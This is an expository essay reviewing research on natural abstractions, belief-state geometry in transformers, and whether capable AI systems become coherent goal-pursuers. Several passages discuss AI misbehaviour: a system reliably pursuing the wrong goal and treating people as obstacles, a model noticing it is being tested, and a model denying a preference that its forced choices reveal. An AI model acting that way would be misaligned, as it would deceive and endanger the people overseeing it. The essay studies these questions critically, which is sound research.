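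Alignment depends on the last two claims together. People care about things like trees and other people, rather than arrangements of atoms, so a developer who wants an AI system to care about the same things needs some way to specify them. Specifying them is much easier if the system already has roughly the same concepts as people. Abstractability alone wouldn't help, because a system could use excellent summaries that no human would recognize.

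The hypothesis allows some minds to lack concepts that others have. Wentworth's example is a prehistoric tribe on an island near the equator, who would never need the concept of snow. But he thinks natural abstractions are roughly discrete, so two minds that both have a concept of snow won't have slightly different ones. In *Natural Abstractions*, a summary and critique of his work, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) treat discreteness as a separate claim that could be false even if learners mostly draw on the same pool of information. For example, one learner might track a gear's speed and its temperature, while another tracks only a weighted sum of the two. If any weights would do, there would be a continuous range of possible concepts and no particular one for a developer to point to.

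### The tests Wentworth proposed

Wentworth considered the hypothesis mainly an empirical claim and suggested a way to test each part. To test abstractability, a researcher would simulate a realistic physical system in detail and check whether the information relevant at a distance is low-dimensional. The researcher would use the same simulation to check whether that information matches concepts people recognize. To test convergence, the researcher would train a network in a simulated environment with known abstractions and look for those abstractions in the network.

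Each experiment has an obvious outcome that would count against the hypothesis. The information might not be low-dimensional, the summaries might not resemble anything in human thought, or a network might predict its environment well without the expected abstractions. But Wentworth did not specify how small a summary had to be or what counted as "approximately the same". A commenter pointed out that an extra dimension nearly always adds a little predictive power, so the useful measure is how much each one adds.

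Wentworth's plan was to work out the abstractions first and then look for them in a network. Nobody had practical algorithms for the first step. He expected to spend at least six months on the project, with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. Almost two years later, Chan, Lang and Jenner complained that there had still been no major empirical test.

### Counting shared neighbours

The evidence people usually cite came from outside this programme. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The *Natural abstractions* entry in Shallow Review, a survey of alignment research, lists the paper among the outputs of the natural abstractions agenda.

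A network turns each input into a list of numbers, its representation of that input. Two networks' lists can't be compared directly, since they may differ in length and the numbers have no shared meaning. Researchers can instead compare which inputs each network places close together. Huh and colleagues used a measure called mutual nearest neighbours, which counts how many of an input's k nearest neighbours are the same in both networks.

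Suppose k is 2 and there are five captioned photographs, showing a dog, a wolf, a cat, a car and a bus. In a vision model, the photographs closest to the dog are the wolf and the cat. In a language model, the captions closest to the dog's are the cat's and the car's. The models share one of the two neighbours, so the dog scores 0.5. If the other four items score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, the overall score is the average of all five, 0.7.

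Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because each item has only four possible neighbours. Two unrelated models would share half of their nearest neighbours on average. The chance score is k/(n − 1), where n is the number of items, or 2/4 here. Rescaling so that chance counts as 0 and perfect agreement as 1 turns 0.7 into (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.4.

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on 19 classification tasks had more similar representations than models that did badly. Sixty of the models shared one design, ResNet, and were trained by contrastive learning, which teaches a model to represent related images similarly and unrelated ones differently. Many of these differed mainly in their training images, some of which were synthetic. A weak model's representations might therefore differ from the others because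 its training images were unusual.

The comparison between vision and language is more interesting because a photograph and a sentence have no raw data in common. The researchers compared three families of language models (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) with five families of vision models, using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They set k to 10 and reported the best score over all pairs of layers. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models. Two of the vision families were versions of CLIP, which learns from captioned images, and these scored higher than the others, as one would expect.

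The highest scores reached only 0.16, which means that the two models shared an average of 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong alignment obscured by noise or poor alignment with major differences left to explain.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" discloses two choices that affected the result. The researchers first tried centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities among all the items, including unrelated ones, and found only a very weak trend. They argued that it may not matter exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates, and switched to a measure based on nearest neighbours. They also found no strong signal when they represented a caption by its last token, so they averaged over all its tokens. Both choices are defensible, but a test is less severe when researchers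 can choose the measure after seeing results from several.

### Correcting for chance and model size

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons larger models can appear more alike than smaller ones when they aren't. The first is width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each item. When the lists are long compared with the number of items, measures such as CKA show similarity even between random data. The second is depth. Researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 24-layer models have 576, which gives the deeper models four times as many opportunities to match by chance.

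The researchers correct for this by shuffling the captions so that each image has the wrong one, then repeating the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. Doing this many times shows what scores the procedure produces when the captions don't match the images. A real score counts only if it exceeds about 95% of the shuffled scores, and the researchers rescale whatever is left.

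They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 images. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models.

| Measure | What it compares | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Similarities among all items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall shape | 0.89 | 0.39 |
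| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which items are close together | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The trend in neighbours survived, but most of the trend in overall structure disappeared. The models matched on which items were close, but not on how close they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They say this refines the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it, since two models with the same overall structure must also have the same neighbours. That is generous to the Platonic hypothesis, which lost support because only the weaker claim it implies survived testing. But the correction did little to weaken the main evidence in the 2024 paper, which came from nearest neighbours.

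*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that comparisons like this change two things at once, because a nearest-neighbour score, unlike CKA, uses only nearby items and ignores distances. The paper separates the two changes and favours "structure over geometry", in the words of its subtitle.

### Fifteen million neighbours

A more serious problem is the small size of the collection, which has only 1,024 images. An image's ten nearest neighbours make up about 1% of it, and some may be only loosely related to the image because nothing closer is available. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) compared the vision model DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA, searching much larger collections for neighbours of the same 1,024 items.

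| Items searched | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million | 0.001 | 0.008 |

Among 15 million items, the two models shared on average less than 1% of each item's ten nearest neighbours. This is about 12,000 times the chance rate, so their representations have something in common, but identical representations would share their neighbours however large the collection. For pairs of models trained on the same kind of data, this share stayed stable as the collection grew, so a larger collection does not by itself lower it.

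Koepke and colleagues illustrate the difference with a photograph of a car. In a large collection, the vision model's closest match may be another car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. When the researchers kept k at 1% of the collection's size, the score stayed steady as the collection grew. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the contents of each category differently. If so, the "local" agreement that Gröger and colleagues found among 1,024 images was also agreement about broad categories.

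In 2024, Huh and colleagues wrote that the next generation of bigger, better models might be even more aligned with one another, which is the closest this case comes to a dated forecast. But when Koepke and colleagues repeated the original comparison with newer language models, the rise in similarity to vision models levelled off. Neither stronger language models nor richer captions produced agreement on fine detail. Earlier studies that they review had already suggested such limits. In 2025 Tjandrasuwita and colleagues found that alignment varied with how much information the two kinds of data share, and Hadgi and colleagues found it weaker for models of three-dimensional shapes.

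### A direction without a size

Wentworth and Huh et al. predicted that better learners would be more alike, but not how similar two models should be. A prediction that gives only a direction can easily come true even if the theory behind it is false. Even if a theory guarantees that similarity will rise, observing a rise gives a Bayes factor of only 2 if the chance of a rise without the theory was 50%, and 1.25 if it was 80%.

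The 204 pairs of models provide less evidence than 204 independent tests would, because they come from three families of language models and five of vision models, all tested on one set of images. If something about those images produces the trend, the trend will appear in every pair.

Leaving out the size also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since its supporters could have claimed success with a score of 0.16 or 0.6. Huh and colleagues suggested that two models can align only up to a limit set by the information their data share. This is sensible, since no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". But until someone calculates that limit, it can accommodate any low score, including 0.008. This flexibility weakens the evidence, as the adjustable parameter does in Howson's example. A score of 0.16 favours, by ten to one, a theory that predicted a score between 0.1 and 0.2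 over a theory that made every score from 0 to 1 equally likely. Chen and colleagues took a bigger risk when they calculated a sample size for the transition in the toy model, and any theorist who predicts an exact shape also takes a bigger risk.

### Other reasons to converge

Some convergence was also known before Wentworth's proposal. In 2019, two years earlier, Kornblith and colleagues found that larger image classifiers were more similar to one another than smaller ones were, a result that Huh and colleagues cite. There are also ordinary reasons to expect convergence. Most of these models are transformers, trained by similar methods on overlapping collections of text or pictures. Huh and colleagues mention that researchers copy successful designs, often aim for human-like performance, and favour whatever runs well on available hardware.

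A supporter can fairly reply that overlapping data do not explain why a language model resembles a vision model that has never processed text. The obvious common cause is the world that both the text and the photographs depict, so comparing vision models with language models gives better evidence than comparing vision models with each other. But people took the photographs, chose them for Wikipedia and wrote the captions, so human categories could have entered both kinds of data whether or not the physical world favours them. The experiment therefore can't separate convergence from human-compatibility. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) adds the prediction that more capable models should become more similar to the human brain, which researchers can test with electrical recordings from the scalp. A positive result would be ambiguous in the same way because, as the paper notes, concepts that people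 use in similar linguistic contexts also tend to produce similar brain activity.

The larger gap is in the derivation. Huh and colleagues support their hypothesis with a theorem about an idealized world in which every event corresponds to exactly one image and one description. They consider a contrastive learner that is trained to recognize which observations occur close together in time. With enough data, the similarity it assigns to two observations a and b is, up to a constant:

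log [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

If two things occur together eight times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is log 8. Since images and descriptions correspond one-to-one with events, a learner trained on either gets the same similarities. *Reality and Practice*, a philosophical response, accepts the observations of convergence but objects that this similarity is a statistic of the data, so the Platonic interpretation doesn't follow from it.

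This theorem doesn't use Wentworth's core idea that noise destroys most information over distance. Chan and colleagues explain why this matters by dividing his agenda into two hypotheses. The universality hypothesis is that many systems learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is that those abstractions can be described mathematically as functions of information that is conserved or repeated in many places. The Platonic results bear on universality, which many people believed for other reasons, but they don't test the mathematical description, which is Wentworth's distinctive contribution.

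The evidence on universality was mixed in 2023. Chan and colleagues noted that image networks often develop similar circuits, and that attention heads with induction-like behaviour appear in language models of many sizes. But McCoy, Min and Linzen had found in 2019 that separate training runs of the language model BERT produced models that generalized differently. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found that small networks trained on the same mathematical task learned different representations, and in different orders, even when the architecture and the order of the data were the same.

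Wentworth accepted much of the critique. He agreed that his theorems concerned infinite limits while real abstractions are finite, that they didn't cover how a mind encodes an abstraction, and that he had been overexcited in making one of his stronger claims. He had run some simple checks on networks that read handwritten digits. He said he had many pieces of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, some of which were hard to show to others, and that he ran experiments to find the right answer rather than to build a defensible case. For the details he hadn't settled, it was hard to tell whether an experiment measured the right thing.

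The dispute over similarity scores shows that he had reason to worry about measurement. But a grantmaker can't use evidence that only the theorist can assess, and it is still unclear what would count against the hypothesis. After being told that systems that fail to converge were not evidence against it, one critic asked a defender what would count as evidence against it.

The re-tests are probably less damaging to Wentworth than to Huh and colleagues. If minds use overlapping sets of low-dimensional summaries, we would roughly expect learners to share broad categories such as "car" and differ over poses and makes. But we would expect the same if captions name the main object in a photograph. Shared categories for visible objects are also the easy part of human-compatibility. A commenter on the 2021 proposal thought that a concept like "tree" might depend mostly on trees, whereas "justice"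 probably depends on human social instincts and their evolutionary history. An AI system could learn "tree" from the physical world and still have a different version of "justice", and captioned photographs are unlikely to reveal the difference.

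## A geometric pattern predicted inside transformers

Computational mechanics is a branch of physics that studies what an observer must keep track of to predict a random process. It can give an exact shape to look for in a model, whereas a forecast that better models will grow more alike doesn't specify how alike. Adam Shai, Paul Riechers and colleagues used it to calculate an intricate shape from the rules that generated a transformer's training data, then looked for that shape in the network's activations.

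### Beliefs as points

The theory starts with a process that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol, or token, at each step. An observer sees the tokens but not the states. The observer's best strategy is to keep a probability for each hidden state and update these probabilities after every token. Researchers call the resulting distribution a belief state, whether or not it involves actual beliefs.

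The revision follows Bayes' rule:

new probability of state j = Σᵢ (old probability of state i) × Pr(token and move to j, starting from i) / total

The total is the sum of the numerators over all j, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

One example is a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. State S₀ always emits 0 and moves to S₁. State S₁ always emits 1 and moves to S_R, which emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and moves back to S₀. An observer assigns probability 1/3 to each state, then sees a 1. The 1 could have come from S₁, with probability 1/3 × 1 = 1/3, which would put the process in S_R. Or it could have come from S_R, with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, which would put the process in S₀. Dividing each probability by their total, 1/2, gives the observer's new belief of 2/3 for S_R and 1/3 for S₀.

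| Tokens seen | S₀ | S₁ | S_R | Chance the next token is 1 | Chance the one after is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

Three of these beliefs give the same forecast for the next token but different forecasts for the token after it. A belief state can therefore contain more than a next-token forecast.

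Since the three probabilities add up to one, each belief is a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. This process produces only seven points, but another, called Mess3, produces infinitely many. Mess3 has three states and three tokens, both labeled A, B and C. At each step it has a 90% chance of staying in its state and a 5% chance of moving to each of the others. It then emits the letter of the state it is now in 85% of the time and each other letter 7.5% of the time. An observer who starts with equal probabilities and sees A, then B, ends up with 36% for state A, 59% for B and 5% for C. If the observer sees B, then A, the probabilities for states A and B are swapped.

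*Why would belief states have a fractal structure* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) explains the shape these points make. Each token shrinks the whole triangle of possible beliefs into a smaller, distorted copy of itself. Three possible tokens give three copies, and the next token makes copies of those copies. Repeating this at ever smaller scales produces a fractal.

### Finding the fractal

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next token of Mess3. At each position the network had 64 activations in its residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. The window was ten tokens long, which allows 59,049 full-length sequences. The researchers knew the correct belief for every sequence, so they used linear regression to fit a map from the 64 activations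 in the final layer to the three probabilities.

The output of this map formed the fractal when plotted. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, so a typical point was about 0.02 from its correct position in a triangle with sides of length 1.4.

A regression with 64 inputs might find a fractal that isn't in the activations, so Shai and colleagues repeated it on checkpoints from earlier in training. The fractal appeared gradually as the network's predictions improved. They also fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%, with a similar error. In a third check, they kept the fractal but shuffled which belief belonged to which sequence. The regression then sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so it could not have produced the fractal from unrelated activations.

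Training accounts for only part of the fit. In a later paper, *The geometry of nonergodic composition*, Ray, Riechers and Shai (2026) trained a transformer on sequences that each came from one of two versions of Mess3. Their linear map captured about 98.5% of the variation in the beliefs after training, compared with 45% in an untrained network. Beliefs depend mostly on recent tokens, and even a network with random weights carries some information about those tokens.

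Shai first published the result in April 2024 in a post with the same title, describing the prediction as made in advance. No dated forecast seems to exist, but any reader can recalculate the fractal from Mess3's probabilities without adjusting anything.

### Beliefs or next-token forecasts?

Mess3 has a drawback as a test, because a network could have passed by tracking only the next-token probabilities, which it is trained to predict. The probability that the next token is A equals 0.66 times the probability that the hidden state is A, plus 0.11, and the same holds for B and C. The correct next-token probabilities therefore form the same fractal as the hidden-state probabilities, at about two-thirds of the size.

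Even so, the result isn't quite automatic, because a transformer's output layer works with the logarithms of these probabilities, which would trace a different shape. But the famous picture can't show that the network tracks anything beyond the next token.

The paper's second process is better suited to that question. It emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer of this process can have 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same next-token forecast. Shai and colleagues found the predicted figure when they joined the activations of all the layers, but not in the final layer or any other single layer. Distances between points in the recovered figure matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with only 0.31 for distances between next-token forecasts.

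Shai and colleagues explain why the figure is missing from the final layer by noting that, just before its output, the network can drop any distinction that doesn't affect the next token. This is reasonable, but it means the theory did not specify which layers to look in. Combining the layers also gives the regression hundreds of inputs, while the process can produce at most 512 different ten-token sequences, so a good fit by chance is more likely than with Mess3. The shuffling and cross-validation were done on Mess3. However, the fit for the second process improved as the network learned, which chance alone would not explain. In a later review of his post, Shai wrote that he wished it had included this experiment.

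### Could it have come out otherwise?

Some readers of the post questioned whether the result was surprising. One argued that a model which predicts these sequences well has to track the probabilities of the hidden states. Wentworth and Lorell agreed in part. Any system that tracks those probabilities by Bayes' rule produces the fractal, so finding it in linear form means only that the network represents the probabilities linearly.

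The strength of this objection depends on the kind of network. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries a single internal state forward. A theorem in computational mechanics implies that, if such a network predicts as well as possible, its state must contain everything about the past that helps predict the future. Shai and Riechers's research organization, Simplex, helped run a hackathon where researchers found the figure in recurrent networks, but that result was almost certain in advance.

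A transformer can access all the earlier tokens in its window, so at each position it could compute only what it needs to predict the next token, then start again from the raw tokens at the following position. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's implication for transformers is much less obvious. Ray and colleagues answer the objection with their mixture of two processes, where beliefs vary in five dimensions and next-token forecasts vary in only two, and they found that their network represented all five dimensions.

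Good prediction also does not require a linear representation. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that perfectly solves the task with the third bit but does not represent its beliefs linearly. The theorems therefore do not establish that gradient descent finds a network that keeps the whole belief at each position, or that the network stores it linearly. The experiments tested both assumptions, and both held in these small networks. The second was already commonly expected, because other researchers had found a linear representation of the board in a network trained on Othello moves.

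A prediction is sharp if it specifies the result in detail, and narrow if few other theories imply the same result. Someone who believes that spirits push the moon along the path Newton's equations describe can predict an eclipse to the minute, but so can astronomers who don't believe in spirits. The fractal is likewise about as sharp as a prediction can be, but not narrow. Anyone who expected near-optimal prediction and linear storage could have calculated the same figure without believing anything else that proponents of computational mechanics say about neural networks. The result therefore gives little reason to prefer computational mechanics to a view that makes only those two assumptions.

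The results exclude some alternatives. A network that kept only its best guess of the hidden state would have produced three clusters of points. One that kept only next-token forecasts would have failed on the third bit and on the mixture. SLT's prediction of the transition in the toy model was simpler than this one but more specific, because treating the network as a regular model gave a different number.

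### Narrower predictions

One might expect attention to alter the figure, since it combines contributions from many earlier tokens at once, while Bayes' rule processes them in order. In *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues found that transformers form intermediate fractals related to the optimal one but distinct from it. They derived equations for belief updating under attention's parallel structure that account for the difference. These shapes depend on how a transformer computes, so they would not follow from a general argument about good predictors.

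In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested two possible geometries for a transformer's activations. They ran five small processes side by side and merged their outputs into single tokens, so that nothing in the data labelled the separate processes. Each process has a three-dimensional hidden space. A network would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions to track every combination of hidden states, but only 5 × 2 = 10 to track the five processes separately. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, compared with the 135 expected if the network tracked every combination. The result also held in larger networks with room for all 242 dimensions.

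Even when random noise made separate tracking less accurate, the networks first settled near ten dimensions and added more later. This experiment is more informative than the fractal one because its result had to count against one of two plausible geometries.

But computational mechanics did not predict which geometry the network would use, since both contain the same information when the processes are independent. The 2024 paper had suggested that a network with the lowest possible loss needs as many dimensions as the process has states, which this result contradicts. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's post had guessed in 2024 that a network would use the geometry with fewer dimensions. A simpler explanation is that the network could be storing only what its output layer needs. The probability of a merged token is the product of five probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms,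 and storing only what is needed to compute it would take at most 12 dimensions. That is hard to distinguish from 10 when the measured number is 11.

### From toy networks to language models

The largest test so far uses models not trained on these processes. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available language models long strings of letters such as "F Q V F Q", generated by 40 hidden processes. They designed 30 of the processes for the study, so the models were unlikely to have seen them before. After many thousands of letters, a linear map could recover the correct beliefs from the activations, with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and the process.

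Balcells and colleagues designed processes in which, unlike in Mess3, a linear fit can separate beliefs from next-token forecasts. In two of the three new families, the activations gave a better estimate of the beliefs than even the correct next-token forecasts would. In the third, this held for about half of the settings in most models. The researchers also replaced the belief encoded in the activations with a different one. The models' output moved towards what a predictor with the new belief would predict, while inserting an unrelated belief had no such effect. This is an advance on the 2024 paper, which had shown only that the information was present.

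The high R² values need some discounting because activations from sequences with no memory, or a memory of one token, also scored surprisingly high in most families. The main model was typically about as accurate as a predictor that remembers the last four tokens, which is some way from optimal, although its middle layers seemed to contain better information than its output used. Balcells and colleagues could not establish whether the extra information in the beliefs affects predictions beyond the next token. Three of the six authors work at Simplex, so this is not an independent replication.

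The pattern is harder to test for in natural text because nobody knows the hidden states of the process that generates it. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose combined activity formed a triangle or a tetrahedron. For each of 13 candidate groups, Levinson tested whether position within the shape predicted upcoming tokens better than the best single feature did. Five groups passed at least one of two versions of the test, while none of three randomly assembled groups passed either. Simplex supported the work with a scholarship.

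With only three controls, all five passes would fall among the real groups about 29% of the time even if random groups were just as likely to pass. Levinson also tried to steer the model's text by moving its activations towards a corner of each figure. The most successful group seemed to represent grammatical person and scored 0.42, but one of the random groups scored 0.36. The grammatical group had also failed the prediction test in the interior of its triangle, where a mixture of beliefs should matter most. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

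### What the geometry could do for safety

Simplex describes the work as a "foundational science for AI Safety" in its funding pitch on Manifund, a website where projects seek charitable grants. Shai and colleagues argue in the 2024 paper that people can't easily interpret or trust language models without understanding how the models' internal structure relates to their training data.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest a more concrete use: running the experiment backwards. Researchers would start with a network trained on real data, look for self-similar patterns in its activations, and infer which hidden variables it tracks. They think the hard part of interpretability is finding out what a network's internal signals represent in the outside world, and this would be a way to start. They also call the gap between theory and practice substantial. Even in the toy network, the fractal was noisy enough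 that someone who didn't know what to look for would have had trouble finding it.

Size is another obstacle, because Shai and colleagues expect the beliefs needed for natural language, or even for a board game, to have more dimensions than the residual stream. A large model would have to compress them, and the 2024 theory doesn't determine what it would discard. One way to compress them is to track independent parts separately, but a reader of Wentworth and Lorell's post suggested that a model short of space might keep only a most likely value and a measure of spread. The beliefs would then no longer form the predicted pattern. In his review, Shai called the research programme a bet that might not be useful at scale.

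Success would still leave much of the alignment problem open. The experiments concern what a network represents about the source of its data, and a system can have accurate beliefs whatever its goals. A reliable map of those beliefs might help someone notice when a model represents its situation as a test. But nobody has yet used belief geometry to find a dangerous property in a model, and the best candidate for such geometry in natural text so far distinguishes "I" from "they".

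## Rival theories of whether capable systems become coherent

Knowing all of a system's beliefs would not settle whether it pursues a consistent goal. Some theorists argue from decision theory that more capable systems will behave more as if they were maximizing a single utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how much the system values it. Others expect more capable systems to behave less consistently. The dispute matters for safety because a powerful system that reliably pursues the wrong goal might treat people as obstacles, while a system with no stable goal would fail in ways more like industrial accidents. Researchers have tested both accounts on language models and found a result supporting each.

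### Money pumps and utility functions

Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent to swap any fruit for one it prefers. A trader can repeat the three swaps indefinitely, taking three cents each round and leaving the agent with the fruit it started with. Decision theorists call this a money pump. It doesn't work on an agent whose preferences are transitive, meaning that if it prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z.

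Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, call preferences coherent if they are transitive and complete. Preferences are complete if, for every pair of outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. A utility function can represent coherent preferences over a finite list of outcomes by giving higher numbers to the outcomes the agent prefers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if an agent's preferences between gambles are coherent and meet two further conditions, it acts as if it were maximizing expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

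The coherence argument holds that inconsistent preferences waste resources, so a capable AI system, or a training process that rewards success, should tend to get rid of them. But the coherence theorems describe only agents that already meet their conditions, and don't show what gradient descent produces. An agent also loses nothing to a money pump, a series of trades that would leave it worse off, unless someone offers it those trades. An agent with incomplete preferences can protect itself by refusing any swap that would leave it with something worse than an option it has already given up.

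Any system maximizes some utility function if an "outcome" can be a whole history of the world. For example, a robot that twitches at random maximizes a function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. To predict anything about a network, a theorist has to assume that its utilities concern recognizable outcomes and that training penalizes inconsistent preferences among them.

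Commercial pressure makes the second assumption more plausible. In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that AI systems have to pursue complex, long-term goals coherently to get anything useful done. On this view, developers will train for coherence even if it doesn't emerge by itself as models grow.

### The hot mess account

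*The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023) proposed the opposite hypothesis, that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. People are apparently the smartest animals, yet they constantly undermine their own plans. When language models misbehave, they almost never pursue a clear alternative goal, and the failure often depends on small details of the prompt or on the random seed. Pursuing only one goal is also a very strict constraint on behaviour, which Sohl-Dickstein expects to become harder to satisfy as systems grow more complex. This expectation needs its own bridging assumption, that training doesn't strengthen the constraint faster than complexity weakens it.

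He tested the idea by surveying 14 scientists he knew. Four of them listed 60 entities in total, including animals, well-known people, institutions and machine learning models. Five ranked the entities by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence, without being told the hypothesis. Within each broad category, the entities ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent.

The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence. The coherence question combined several ideas, including how well a single utility function explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. An organization with many complicated aims could do badly on the first and well on the second. Sohl-Dickstein also acknowledged that crows might seem less coherent than sea anemones only because people understand less of what crows do.

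Sohl-Dickstein concluded that people should worry less about a superhuman system pursuing the wrong goal. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a reply on LessWrong, suggested asking how much influence a system has on its environment instead of how coherent it is. Sohl-Dickstein had raised a similar difficulty. He described a system's effective capability as roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If total capability rises from 10 to 100 while that fraction falls from 80% to 30%, effective capability rises from 8 to 30.

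Sohl-Dickstein made a dated prediction in a footnote to the essay. He wrote that when a superintelligent AI does something people don't want, the cause will mostly be variance (unpredictable behaviour) rather than bias (reliable pursuit of some other goal). He also wrote that it would be a warning sign if intelligence and coherence started to rise together.

### Fitting utilities to forced choices

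Mazeika and colleagues reported a rise of this kind two years later. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid striking Earth. They then gave a language model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They generally asked each question ten times, showed each pair in both orders, and combined the answers into a probability of choosing one outcome over the other. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, a program chose which pairs to ask about, concentrating on those where the preference looked close.

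They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which describes the utility of each outcome by a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Pr(x chosen over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets. If the means are 1 apart and both variances are 0.5, the language model should choose x about 84% of the time. If the curves also predict choices that the researchers left out of the fitting, a single ranking accounts for most of the language model's answers.

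Mazeika and colleagues report results for 23 models in the main text, though an appendix lists 33. The models range from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to a Llama model with 405 billion, and include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, made more decisive choices, and a utility function fitted those choices better. The utility they assigned to a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible results. For the largest models, preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% for random answers.

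Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the fitted utilities predicted free-form answers. They asked questions such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The researchers concluded that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense".

### Preferences, comprehension and noise

Larger models may give more consistent answers simply because they understand the questions better. Their training text comes from people who share many preferences, such as preferring money to asteroid strikes, so a model that reproduces those preferences more accurately will also answer more consistently. Mazeika and colleagues themselves suggest that overlapping training data explains why larger models' utilities resemble one another. One could have expected much of the trend without coherence arguments.

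Less random variation could also explain part of the fall in cycles. Suppose a model has one fixed, transitive ranking and follows it with probability p in each comparison. Its answers about three outcomes then form a cycle with probability p(1 − p), which is 9% when p is 0.9 and about 1% when p is 0.99, even though the ranking is the same in both cases.

Earlier research had shown that superficial changes to a prompt can alter a model's answers, so Mazeika and colleagues repeated the questions in seven languages and with different wording, typing errors, option labels and surrounding text. The utilities remained highly correlated, though these checks covered only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. When outcomes differ as much as an asteroid strike and a gift of $500,000, the correlation can also stay high even if many close choices change. They also note that GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people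 above another's when asked directly, even though its forced choices imply that it does. They interpret this as a hidden preference, but a sceptic could answer that two ways of asking about the same preference gave different results.

A related problem is that a model's choice can depend on the order of the options. When GPT-4o had no clear preference between two outcomes, it often chose "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how models express indifference when they have to choose. They show that averaging over both orders makes the utilities predict held-out choices much better, but it would also do so if the model had a meaningless habit of favouring one letter. Adding a "no preference" option would test for indifference more directly.

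It is also unclear whether these preferences belong to the model or to the role it is playing. When a model was prompted to answer as particular politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. The same network can therefore produce very different preferences depending on the role in its prompt, which makes a coherent set of answers weaker evidence of a stable goal.

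### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein returned to his footnote as an author of a paper from the Anthropic Fellows Program, a research scheme run by the AI company Anthropic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

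Bias measures how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance measures how much the results differ from one run to the next. Error-incoherence is 0 if a model makes the same mistake every time. For example, suppose a model writes a program ten times, and each version scores 1 if it passes a test and 0 if it fails. If all ten versions fail, error-incoherence is 0.

| Passes out of ten | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
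|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
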